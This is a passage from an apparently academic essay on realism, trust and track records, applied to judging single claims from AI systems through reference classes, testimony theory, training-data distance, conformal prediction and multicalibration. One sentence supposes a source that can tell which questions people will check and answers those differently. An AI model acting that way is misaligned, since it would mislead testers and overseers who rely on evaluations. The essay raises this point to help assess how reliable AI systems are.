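In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) uses the theory to divide the work between philosophers and scientists. The only general claim in his realism is that experience can support scientific claims very strongly, though never with certainty. Scientists in the relevant field must judge whether it supports a particular claim. Norton thinks the evidence that the universe expanded from a big bang is strong, but that every theory of quantum gravity is still speculative. He rejects the pessimistic induction because accepting it means discounting the present evidence for every science without examining any of it.

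Norton also shows that a whole theory can be too large a unit. When a kilogram of water boils at normal pressure, its internal energy rises by 2,087 kilojoules and its entropy by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Measurements support both figures very strongly, and physicists agree that the water really gained that much energy. But since Clausius introduced entropy in 1865, they have argued about whether it is a real physical quantity, a measure of randomness or information, or only a tool for working out which way a process will run. So even when two figures in the same theory are equally well supported, we may have reason to take one literally and hesitate over the other.

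### What strict localists give up

Leah Henderson objected in 2018 that localists give something up when they protect their position against arguments from history. As Elliott reports her argument, it begins with the observation that people defend a challenged piece of reasoning by showing that it belongs to a generally respectable kind. If an antirealist doubts the case for some new particle, a realist can answer that scientists have often reasoned this way before and that the reasoning has a "good track record historically".

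Strict localists can't give this answer, because they have argued that what makes an inference good is so specific to its context that we can learn little from the record of similar inferences elsewhere. If they relaxed this claim and appealed to the record, an antirealist could revive the pessimistic induction by pointing to the occasions when the same kind of reasoning failed. Henderson concludes that the localist has "fewer resources than the globalist for dealing with the historical anti-realist".

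A localist might answer that the facts of the domain justify the inference, as with bismuth. Elliott responds that past scientists also thought they knew the relevant facts. His example is Stanford's argument about the alternatives that scientists fail to think of. Reasoning by elimination is valid and goes wrong only when someone has left a possible explanation off the list. Answering that this happens only in some contexts doesn't help the localist, because Stanford argues that scientists are bad at telling which context they are in.

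Henderson's objection applies at least as strongly to judging an AI system strictly one claim at a time, though neither she nor Elliott discusses AI. The system's record hardly matters when it provides a proof that the user can follow, but it may be most of what the user has to go on when the system provides only a claim, or an argument whose premises the user can't check.

Elliott thinks the objection defeats individualism but not every form of localism. We can ask how reliable one method has been on similar problems, instead of how reliable scientific reasoning is in general. This is a smaller group of cases, but it still has a track record.

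### Kinds of difficulty

To decide which problems are similar, Elliott asks what makes them hard. He describes five sources of difficulty:

- The subject may be inaccessible. It may be too small, too distant or too complex to observe, or it may lie in the past or the future.
- It may be unfamiliar, and so unlike everyday things that our concepts don't fit it well. Quantum physics is the usual example.
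- The theory may be so complicated that its implications take decades to work out. Natural selection seemed to need continuous variation, which biologists thought Mendel's genetics ruled out, until Herman Nilsson-Ehle calculated that ten genetic factors could produce about sixty thousand variations of one trait.
- The subject may change, sometimes because people study it. Diagnoses of multiple personality disorder rose quickly once the condition became widely known.
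- The form of the question may make it hard. It is usually easier to describe the present state of something than to explain what caused it.

A method that overcomes one difficulty may be useless against another. Microscopes made bacteria visible, but no instrument will let anyone observe a living dinosaur. Ruling out alternatives works well for some questions about the distant past because they have few possible answers. For example, either all animals descend from a single common ancestor or they don't, so nobody can have overlooked a third option. Scientists are much more likely to have overlooked an alternative in fundamental physics, so Stanford's examples should worry us more about physics than about the ancestry of animals.

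This is the most useful proposal of the group. It keeps the track record that Henderson wanted, and its reason for limiting that record doesn't depend on how universities organize their departments. It also allows questions to be grouped together or kept apart whether or not they come from the same science.

It is hard to judge each combination of method and difficulty separately in historical cases. Scientists usually use several methods on a problem that is difficult in several ways, so when a theory fails, it may be unclear which combination was to blame. Two difficulties together may also cause trouble that neither would cause alone. Elliott has no general solution, but hopes that careful study of many cases will sometimes separate the causes. A method's poor record also doesn't prove that a theory is false, because scientists may have other good evidence for it. People who test AI systems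 have an advantage when they can check the answers, because they can change one difficulty at a time, for example by asking the same question about a common drug and a rare one.

### One claim in many groups

Elliott deliberately leaves open how broadly to define a method or a difficulty, so we still have to choose which group to use. Philosophers call this general problem the reference class problem, and one of Norton's examples illustrates it. He calculates from an American life table that a 20-year-old has on average 20,319 days left to live. Someone who lives exactly that long and concludes each morning that today is not the last day will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. But the 20-year-old may also be a smoker, a motorcyclist and the child of long-lived parents, and each of these groups has a different life expectancy.

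A similar problem affects reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this problem in 1998, calling it the generality problem. Suppose a man looks out of his window, sees a maple tree, and believes that it is a maple. He formed this belief by using his eyes, by looking through glass, and by judging the species of a tree from its leaves. These processes are not equally reliable, and reliabilists have to say which one determines whether his belief is justified.

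Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, raises the generality problem against realists who use reliabilism to defend the no-miracles argument against a charge of circularity. He argues that their defence fails because they can't solve the problem without making assumptions about particular scientific theories.

The same choice arises with a single claim from an AI system. Imagine that a pharmacist asks whether a patient can take a common antibiotic together with a drug for a very rare disease. The system answers that the antibiotic will double the amount of the other drug in the patient's blood. Testers have already checked many of its earlier answers, with these invented results:

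| Group | Answers checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94% |
| Recalled facts on any subject | 5,000 | 4,550 | 91% |
| Questions about rare drugs | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The new claim belongs to all three groups. If the pharmacist relies on sources that are right nine times out of ten, she will accept the answer if she judges it by the score for medicine or for recalled facts, but reject it if she judges it by the score for rare drugs. She can't detect the weakness on rare drugs from the medicine score, because leaving out all 40 questions about them would raise that score only from 94% to about 95%.

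She shouldn't simply choose the smallest group. Perhaps six of the 40 questions were about drugs whose names begin with M, and the system answered all six correctly. That record gives her no reason to trust its answer about a new drug whose name also begins with M. A drug's rarity is plausibly connected with how often the system makes mistakes, but the first letter of its name isn't.

Elliott's approach suggests asking why this question might be hard for the system. If the system is recalling something from its training data, the main difficulty may be that few people have written about the drug. In that case, a question about an obscure local by-law could be a better comparison than a question about aspirin. But the system may instead have inferred the interaction from the fact that the antibiotic blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other drug. The relevant record would then be its record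 with inferences of that kind, which could be better or worse than 65%. The pharmacist may not be able to tell from the answer how the system produced it.

She can also follow Park and Fitzpatrick and look for evidence about the interaction itself, such as a study that measured drug levels in the blood of volunteers given both drugs. With good evidence of that sort, she wouldn't need to choose a group. Without it, she should give most weight to the record on rare drugs. Forty answers allow only a rough estimate, but a system that was right nine times out of ten on such questions would hardly ever get 14 of 40 wrong.

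## From trusting experts and instruments to trusting AI

A pharmacist who phones a human specialist about a rare drug has much the same problem as one who asks an AI system. She can't check the answer herself, so she has to decide how much to rely on the specialist's record on other questions. Magnus (2011) applies the retail approach to such sources in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, and suggests that trusting an expert is like using an instrument.

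### Microscopes

He was replying to the philosopher Eric Barnes, who had turned the no-miracles argument into an argument about scientists. Scientists keep making predictions that come true, which would be a miracle if they were guessing. Their methods are therefore probably reliable, and the theories behind those methods are probably close to the truth. An antirealist can accept that the methods are reliable, but only for observable things. Barnes answers that everyone infers things they haven't seen, such as a mouse in the wall from its droppings, and that the same kind of reasoning leads to electrons.

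Magnus doesn't think this settles the matter, because it assumes that mice and electrons are relevantly similar, which the antirealist denies. Microscopes provide a better argument. People with sharp eyes can check a weak microscope against things they can see without it. When they then look at something smaller, they have a positive reason to believe what they see, because they are using the same microscope. They can check a stronger microscope against the weak one where their ranges overlap, and continue to smaller and smaller things. This is a retail argument because it supports realism only about things that microscopes can detect.

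An AI system has some of this continuity. A trained network is a set of numbers called weights, and unless the developer changes them, the same weights produce both the museum's Akkadian translations and the reading of the Indus seal. But a doctor also uses the same brain to talk about medicine and cars, and being reliable about medicine doesn't make her reliable about cars. Light passes through a microscope's lenses in the same way whether or not the specimen is visible to the naked eye, yet an ordinary light microscope can't separate details much closer together than about 200 nanometres, however well it has performed on larger ones. We know about this limit because we understand how lenses work, but we understand much less about how a large network gets from a photograph to a sentence.

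The museum also lacks the overlap that lets scientists check one microscope against the next. It could test the system on clear Akkadian tablets, then on damaged ones that specialists can only just read, to learn how accuracy changes as the work gets harder. But it couldn't extend these tests to the seals, because no specialist can read even an easy one.

Continuity is even weaker evidence if a source can tell which questions people will check, because it may then answer those questions differently from the rest. Magnus imagines a world where caged animals reproduce by different means from wild ones, so breeding experiments there would reveal little about heredity in nature.

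### Where an expert's competence ends

Magnus argues that if we trust an expert on matters we can check, we should give some weight to their opinion on matters we can't. But every expert's competence has limits. We trust an elderly physicist less about vitamins or a recent election than about physics. Some limits are harder to identify. An expert on viruses has more authority on viral infections than on bacterial ones, and the difference between the two lies in organisms too small to see. So anyone who correctly identifies the limits of that expert's authority must believe something about those organisms.

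He uses this as a retail argument for realism. He also cites studies by Frank Keil and others, who found that even preschool children group experts by how the world works beneath its surface. An antirealist could reply that patients only have to act as if viruses exist. He answers that trusting an expert means believing what the expert says. But a patient can take a drug on a doctor's advice without any view about what causes the illness. Still, he is right that someone has to know a fair amount about the subject to say where an expert's competence ends, whether or not that knowledge amounts to full belief.

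Knowing the subject may not be enough to judge where an AI system is reliable, and the user may also need to know something about the system. We expect a virologist who understands one virus to be good on related ones, because people learn a subject in connected pieces. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that these systems often achieve a kind of understanding, but that it is only weakly unified compared with the scientific ideal. If so, a good answer to one question is weaker evidence about neighbouring questions than it would be with a virologist. The pharmacist might know exactly how two drugs are related and still misjudge how well the system's record on one carries over to the other.

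Mistakes about these limits matter more to people who defer completely. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should weigh an AI system's outputs together with their other reasons. Lange rejects the view that the outputs should replace those reasons once the system has proved reliable enough to count as an authority. Replacing them could prevent a user from overruling a correct answer on a question within the system's competence, but on a question just outside it, the user would have set aside the reasons that might have exposed a wrong answer.

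### Testimony in general, or this speaker on this matter

Philosophers have a similar dispute about testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker reliable, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces back to David Hume. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to.

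C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that global reductionism sets an impossible standard. To check what Alice says, I may have to rely on Bill, and to check Bill I may have to rely on Carly, so my checking is either circular or endless. Nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology first-hand. Another objection is that testimony isn't all of one kind. People are usually reliable about what music they like and often less reliable about politics, so an average over everything they say isn't very informative. Asay objects in much the same way to treating science as a single unit.

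Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that a global justification looks hopeless, because children acquire a language and a picture of the world by trusting what adults tell them. But she denies that we need one. She thinks it is enough if a hearer can sometimes get independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance. "Trustworthy" here means, roughly, that if the speaker asserted the claim on that occasion, it would be true.

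Fricker wants trustworthiness to be a fact about the speaker, and not just a consequence of the claim being true. If a specialist tells a pharmacist that two drugs interact, and she already knows this, she can count it as a correct answer. As correct answers accumulate, she has grounds for trusting the specialist more widely. Deciding how much more widely raises the reference class problem again, and Fricker's definition doesn't solve it.

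The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes difficulties for local reductionism. Three-year-olds have no independent evidence that their parents are reliable, yet they seem justified in believing them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Psychologists have also found evidence that people are bad at detecting false testimony. In *Critical notice*, a review of Coady's book, Fricker (1995) requires positive reasons from adults but not from children.

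None of this work was about AI, but local reductionism is easier to defend for AI than for human testimony. People who use AI systems have usually already learned a language and a good deal about the world. Testers can also check thousands of answers against measurements and records without asking another AI system, so they can avoid Coady's circle.

The default right to trust, however, is harder to extend to AI. One traditional reason for this right, from Thomas Reid, is that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. The traveller can also reason that a passer-by has little to gain by lying about a hotel. Whether a network tends to produce true sentences depends on how its developers trained it, so a user needs some evidence that the training worked for questions like hers.

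### A no-miracles argument for AI models

In 2024, Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel adapted the no-miracles argument to try to infer from an AI system's success what must be inside it. The original argument concludes that a theory is approximately true, but it would be odd to call the numbers that make up a trained network true. They therefore replaced truth with accuracy, in the sense that a map can represent a city accurately without being true or false.

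Let A mean that a system accurately represents its target, S that it succeeds at prediction, and F the observed rate of success among systems of its kind. As Pizzochero and Ratti set it out, the argument has the same form as the frequency-based argument for theories:

- P(S|A,F) is high: an accurate system will probably succeed.
- P(S|not-A,F) is low: an inaccurate one probably won't.
- Therefore P(A|S,F) is high: a successful system is probably accurate.

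The main example from 2024 is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At an international competition in 2020, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. The argument is that this accuracy would be very hard to explain if AlphaFold2 systematically misrepresented how proteins fold. The argument's three proponents claim only that it is as good as the no-miracles argument for theories. An antirealist could agree that the two arguments are equally good and treat that as a further reason to reject both.

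Some philosophers doubt that a network can represent anything by itself. Boge has argued that talk of representations inside a network is at best metaphorical unless a human interprets the network. The version of the argument in *Explaining AI's successes* avoids this objection by concluding only that the system contains quasi-representations, which need not be *about* anything. This makes the argument compatible with some kinds of antirealism. The weaker conclusion makes little difference to a user, who needs the structures inside the system to match the world, whether or not they are about it.

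The argument covers predictive AI systems that scientists use, so it needs a success rate for that population that counts the failures. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that nobody has access to the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model. A survey of published systems would therefore greatly overstate the rate, much as a survey of accepted theories would overstate the success rate of theories. Researchers could get a more accurate rate in a single field by registering every model before testing it, but the result would again apply only to that field.

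*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends no-miracles reasoning to networks that carry out general tasks, such as modelling language and writing code. It argues that their success would be miraculous if they captured nothing of the structure of their training data. That is plausible, but the argument has to be made task by task, because a network's success at writing code is no evidence that it has captured anything about drug interactions.

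Even for one task, the conclusion is about the system, not any single output. An accurate map may have one street in the wrong place, and the accuracy of the rest doesn't help someone looking for that street. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction, which would be pointless if the system's general accuracy settled how far to believe all of them. To infer from a system's accuracy that a particular output is true, a user needs some reason to think that the output depends on what the system has got right.

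### Distance from the training data

Pizzochero and Ratti offer one way to look for such a reason, starting from the distinction between accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates evidence if scientists built it to fit that evidence, and predicts it if they didn't. Many philosophers think a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit what they already know.

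Training a network selects one set of weights from an enormous number of possible sets. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the selection works on patterns, not on individual examples. A new slide from the hospital that supplied the training slides may share all its relevant patterns with them, in which case a correct answer on it is still an accommodation. A slide from another hospital shares only some of the patterns, so a correct answer on it is partly a prediction.

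Their breast cancer classifier shows how they measure this. They trained five copies of a small standard network from scratch, each with a different random starting point and up to 32,000 image patches. The AUROC scores in the opening section (0.98 at the same hospital and 0.94 at the second) are averages over the five copies, but the results on distance come from only one.

Before giving its answer, the network converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Patches that it processes in similar ways get similar lists. The researchers treat each list as an arrow with a length of 1, find the *k* training patches whose arrows end nearest to that of the new patch, and average the distances to them. They then divide by √2, the largest distance possible, because none of the numbers is negative and two arrows can therefore be at most at right angles. The result is a score between 0 and 1:

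S = (average distance to the *k* nearest training patches) / √2

The medians in the opening section, 0.11 for right answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, are for *k* = 10 neighbours. At that setting, nine in ten of the right answers on patches from the second hospital scored below 0.21, and the highest scored 0.36. Wrong answers also tended to score higher than right ones with 1, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

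With these figures, we can grade trust output by output. Suppose, to invent an example, that the network classifies 900 of 1,000 patches correctly, and that we call a patch "far" from the training data if it scores above about 0.2. Roughly half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones would then be for far patches.

| Distance from the training data | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
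| Near | 810 | 50 | 6% |
| Far | 90 | 50 | 36% |

Anyone who knew only that the network was right 90% of the time would trust both groups equally. Dividing the record by domain or type of claim wouldn't reveal the difference either, because all the patches come from one hospital and every answer is the same type of claim. Using the score still relies on track records, but it sorts single outputs into groups that each have their own. But most of the far answers in the example are still correct, and half of the mistakes are in the near group, where the score gives no warning.

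Which hospital a slide came from mattered less than one might expect. For correct answers, the median score was between 0.10 and 0.18 at the training hospital and between 0.10 and 0.19 at the second one, depending on the number of neighbours. Treating the hospitals as separate domains would have obscured how similarly the network processed most of their slides.

It is less clear how much the score tells a user beyond the network's own confidence, which fell as distance increased. Among correct answers, the rank correlation between confidence and distance was −0.85, where −1 would mean that they always moved in opposite directions. If the network is also unsure about most of its distant mistakes, a user could find them without measuring distances. The score would be most useful for distant mistakes that the network makes with high confidence, and the published comparison doesn't show how common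 those are. Calculating the score also requires access to the training data and the network's internal activity, which most users of commercial systems don't have.

### A larger model

A small classifier may reveal little about the systems that scientists rely on, so Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that Meta's researchers trained on tens of millions of protein sequences. It fills in missing amino acids, much as a language model fills in missing words. Pizzochero and Ratti took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ends, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in.

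They lacked the computing resources to measure distances to the full training set, so they used a random sample of 10,000 older sequences. For the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 supplied correctly, the median score was 0.17 with ten neighbours, and the highest was 0.43. Using the full training set could only have brought the nearest neighbours closer. They conclude that most of a large model's successes also lie close to its training data.

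This is weaker evidence for grading outputs than the cancer experiment. They report scores only for the correct answers, so the figures don't show whether the wrong ones were further away. They also calculate one score for each protein by averaging over all its amino acids. If the model fills twenty gaps in a protein and gets five wrong, all twenty answers have the same score. A long chatbot answer with one false sentence would present the same problem if someone calculated a single distance for the whole answer.

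### What training explains

Pizzochero and Ratti use these results to pose a dilemma for the no-miracles argument about AI. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, AI models almost never achieve it, so the argument has almost no success to explain. If success includes correct answers on data that only partly resembles the training data, models do succeed, but this is no miracle, because training selected them for the patterns that the old and new data share.

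A looser definition that counts any correct answer on a new example wouldn't help, because a classifier could do well on new slides from its own hospital by relying on how that hospital stains them. If it also does well at another hospital, staining is a less likely explanation for its success. This is why Pizzochero and Ratti think passing such tests should raise our confidence that the model has captured something about the disease.

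The strict half of the dilemma is the weaker one. They define a pure prediction as a correct answer on something that shares no patterns with the training data, and they say such an answer could only be luck. No model could meet this standard reliably, so it is a poor test of whether models succeed. They consider whether the standard would also make general relativity's prediction that starlight bends an accommodation. They answer that Einstein was guided by principles that didn't come from the data, while a network gets nearly everything specific to its subject from its training examples.

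The 2024 version of the argument already contains a reply to the other half. Its proponents distinguish how we came to have a successful system from why that system succeeds. A strict qualifying tournament explains why all the finalists at Wimbledon are good, but to explain why a particular finalist wins matches, we must mention her serve or her fitness. Similarly, training explains how AlphaFold2 came to have its weights. The same weights would predict protein structures equally well if they had appeared on a server by chance, and we would still want to know what made them work.

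This reply seems right. Both sides can accept that the cancer classifier has captured something common to the two hospitals, while disagreeing about whether its success needs a realist explanation. But neither side gives users a reason to trust the classifier on slides that have little in common with its training data. The reply about Wimbledon doesn't either, since a player's success on grass is limited evidence of how she would do on clay.

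### Whether reliability in a context is enough

Even if we can't explain how a system works, we may be able to show by testing that it is reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to justify trusting it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted view that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen argues that such trust is possible only between people who can answer for what they do, and that nobody can answer in this way for everything an opaque network has picked up during training.

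Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it in that sense. They need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. On this view, most users depend on ordinary human testimony. A biologist who has never checked an AlphaFold prediction is relying on the people who did, and she can ask about their methods and reputation as she would with any other result.

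Duede also thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he denies that a track record is enough to justify it. Developers can train many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave differently in use. In some kinds of data, unusual cases are so common and so varied that even a large test will miss many of them. Since nobody can read a network's general rules from its weights, scientists can rarely say beforehand where it will fail.

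He argues that we have further grounds for trusting instruments and experts. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks electrons loose from a gas and sets off an electrical charge, so a physical process connects the reading to the world. A computer simulation has no such connection, but scientists know the equations and mathematical methods behind it. When a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, the physicist can rely on the mathematician's reputation because others can check the proof. He thinks that with a deep learning model we have no comparable physical process, no known principles, and no reasons that anyone can inspect.

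One of his own examples makes the contrast less sharp. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't understand how their lenses worked, but they were justified in trusting their telescopes once they had established the conditions under which the instruments performed well. A network's weights, like a telescope's lenses, don't change between tests. But we can usually describe an instrument's limits in simple terms, such as a range of temperatures, whereas nobody has a full list of the features of a slide that affect a classifier. A network's limits are therefore harder to find, but testing provides the same kind of evidence in both cases.

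Durán defends computational reliabilism. He agrees that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, but he accepts evidence of reliability beyond test scores, including formal methods, the competence of the experts involved and the practices of their field. This helps with Duede's worry, although someone still has to decide what the algorithm is reliable at.

Much of the disagreement between Ortmann and Duede depends on how wide a context is. If new slides come from the same hospital and are prepared in the same way, a random sample of marked slides gives a good estimate of the error rate, even if nobody understands the network. Duede's objections are strongest when conditions change, or when a rare kind of slide matters more than its share of the sample. He expects progress from experiments that investigate the model itself, and measuring how far each new slide lies from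 the training data is one such experiment. If the hospital changes its stain, its doctors could use these distances to choose which slides to check first, but pathologists would still have to mark a new sample to estimate the new error rate.

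## What an average score says about a single claim

Checking a fair sample of claims gives an error rate for the whole group, but a user usually wants to know whether to believe one particular claim. The group's rate can be a poor guide to that claim if the system is much more accurate on some claims in the group than on others.

### Two groups behind one score

Suppose testers check 10,000 of a system's claims and find 9,500 correct, a score of 95%. The system is right on 99% of the 9,000 claims about common subjects, but on only 59% of the 1,000 claims about rare subjects.

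Anyone who picks a claim at random from the 10,000 has a 95% chance of picking a correct one, and users who ask about rare subjects a tenth of the time can expect the same. But someone who asks equally from both groups will get correct answers only 79% of the time, and someone who asks only about rare subjects 59%. In general, the accuracy a user can expect is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the system's accuracy in one group and each w is that group's share of the user's questions. A published score combines the system's accuracies with the shares in the testers' sample, which may be nothing like the user's.

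The overall score only loosely limits the error rate within a group of claims, which can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the sample. With 5% errors overall, the system could be wrong on half the claims in a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, or on every claim in a group that makes up a twentieth. Testers who had only the overall score would need it to be at least 99.5% to guarantee 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the sample.

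### What separate scores cost

Testers could publish a separate score for each group, but they would need to check enough claims in each one. If the error rate is p, the chance that n checks in a row turn up no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So testers who find no errors in n checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a group's error rate is below 1%, they need about 300 checks without an error.

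With 50 domains and six types of claim, there are 300 combinations, and checking 300 claims in each would take 90,000 checks. At ten minutes a check, that is 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one person working full time.

Even this assumes that the checks find no errors. With one error, the testers would need about 475 checks to reach the same bound. A combination with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. If the true rate were exactly 1% for every combination, about 15 of the 300 combinations would still pass by chance.

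Finding the bad groups takes far fewer checks than certifying the good ones. A system that is right 59% of the time has about a 1 in 200 chance of getting ten answers right in a row. Ten checks in each combination, or 3,000 in all, would therefore reveal nearly every weakness as severe as the one on rare subjects.

### Borrowing from other domains

Statisticians often compromise between one score for everything and a separate score for each group, a method called partial pooling. They treat the overall score as if it were a small number of earlier checks in the new domain, and then add the real ones. For example, a prior worth 20 observations at 95% counts as 19 correct answers and one wrong one. If testers then check ten claims in the new domain and find six correct, they estimate its accuracy at (19 + 6)/(20 + 10), or 83%. With a prior worth k observations at accuracy m, and r correct answers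 in n checks, the estimate is

(km + r)/(k + n)

The domain's own record counts for more as it grows. If 60 of 100 claims are correct, the estimate falls to 66%, and if 600 of 1,000 are, it falls to 61%.

The size of the prior should depend on how much accuracy varies between domains. Using a prior worth 20 observations amounts to assuming a standard deviation of just under five percentage points around the 95% average. Suppose testers have thoroughly checked ten domains, and the system scored 99% in nine of them and 59% in the tenth. The average is still 95%, but the standard deviation is 12 points, so the matching prior is worth only about 2.3 observations. With that prior, six correct answers out of ten give an estimate of 67% instead of 83%.

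If nobody can check any claims in the new domain, however, the size of the prior makes no difference. When n and r are both zero, the formula gives 95% for any k, so the domain is assigned the overall average. The museum would put the accuracy of the Indus readings at 95% without having learned anything about them. In the ten-domain example, this 95% would only mean a nine in ten chance that the system scores 99% in the new domain and a one in ten chance that it scores 59%.

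We could reasonably extend the verdict from the checked domains to the new one if they were exchangeable, meaning that we had no prior reason to expect the system to do better or worse in the new one. That is hard to believe of a domain nobody can check, since developers couldn't have trained the system on correct answers there either. The museum already faced Magnus and Callender's problem of the two urns, and the lack of correct answers to train on is a reason to expect the second urn to be worse.

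Testers could rank the checkable domains by how hard they are to check and see whether accuracy falls as checking gets harder. They could also record claims that nobody can check yet, such as forecasts, and mark them once the answers are known. If accuracy held up in both cases, 95% would be easier to defend. Testers could also pool the new domain only with domains that are hard for similar reasons, as Elliott's approach suggests, instead of with everything the system does. All of these methods still require an assumption about how far the pattern extends, and without evidence for that assumption, publishing no figure would be more accurate than publishing 95%.

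### Guarantees on average and for each case

Conformal prediction is a way to attach guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs without knowing how the model works. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate it with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the common "split" version, the doctor fits a model to some past patients and uses it to predict the results of, say, 99 others. She ranks the 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 6 mmHg, she gives each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

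If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true even of a bad model, though a bad model will produce wide ranges. With n past errors and a permitted error rate of α, the doctor uses the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

But the guarantee is only an average over patients. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and never right for anyone under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with exactly the same age, symptoms and family history. In symbols, if X is what the doctor knows about a patient, Y is the result and C(X) is the range she gives, the two guarantees are:

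- On average: P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α
- For each case: P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

Vladimir Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully provide the guarantee for each case if it must work for every possible distribution of the data and has a finite number of past cases. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that provides this guarantee must give ranges with infinite average width at almost every x, except for values of x that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. If no past patient was exactly like this one, we can't use the data to rule out that something unusual happens to people exactly like this. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk recommends aiming for a guarantee that holds approximately, or in the limit as data accumulate. That becomes possible if we assume that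 similar patients have similar results.

Extending the theorem to AI is an inference. Written questions are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the evidence has the same gap when a question is new. A system's past answers can't guarantee that its answer to a new question is correct unless we assume that it is about equally reliable on similar questions. The theorem doesn't affect evidence about the claim itself.

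Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the subgroup is defined. A crude way is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall, for the same reason that the testers needed a score of 99.5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must work for every distribution and no exact set of features has a positive probability of recurring. The only possible improvement comes from giving some randomly chosen patients an empty range.

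Better guarantees are possible if someone names the groups in advance. A doctor can sort past patients by age and sex and rank the errors within each group separately. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, describes a guarantee of this kind proposed by Lei and Wasserman. Under mild assumptions, it approaches the guarantee for each case as data accumulate. But the collection of groups has to be simple compared with the amount of data. Barber and colleagues show that if the collection is flexible enough to pick out every possible subset of almost any 2n + 2 cases, where n is the number of past cases, the crude method is again about the best available.

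### Calibration within named groups

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer instead of a range. The scores are calibrated if each score, such as 80%, matches the percentage of claims with that score that are correct. In the example of 10,000 claims, a system that gave every claim a score of 95% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores would be 4 points too low on common subjects and 36 points too high on rare ones.

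Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it can be achieved for any collection of sufficiently large groups. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a definition that shows why size matters. For each group, they take every score v that the predictor gives and square the gap between v and the share of those claims that are correct. They then average the squared gaps, weighting each score by how often it occurs in the group. The average must not exceed

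α/μ

where α is a chosen tolerance and μ is the group's share of all cases. With α at 0.001, the typical gap can be no more than about 4 points in a group that makes up half the cases, but it can be 32 points in a group that makes up 1%. So multicalibration promises least for rare subjects.

A simple algorithm can enforce the rule. It finds the group and score where the score differs most from the observed share of correct answers, allowing for the number of cases. It then replaces the score for that group with that share, and repeats. In the example, it would change the score for rare subjects from 95% to 59%, then the score for common subjects from 95% to 99%.

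Calibrating by group can only correct weaknesses in groups that someone has thought to name. Fedorova and colleagues tested a predictor for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, after calibrating it separately for each topic. Among new answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76% and 75% were correct, so the scores looked reliable. They then divided these answers by whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, considered several plausible answers. Only 50% were correct when it did, compared with 91% of the rest. The average score was about 76% in both groups.

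Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the average squared difference between scores and outcomes by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone. Groups based only on reasoning also made the scores better calibrated across topics, even though the adjustment didn't use topics. For this model, then, the reasoning behind an answer revealed errors that the question's topic didn't. The pharmacist had no such information about the system's answer on the two drugs.

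### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

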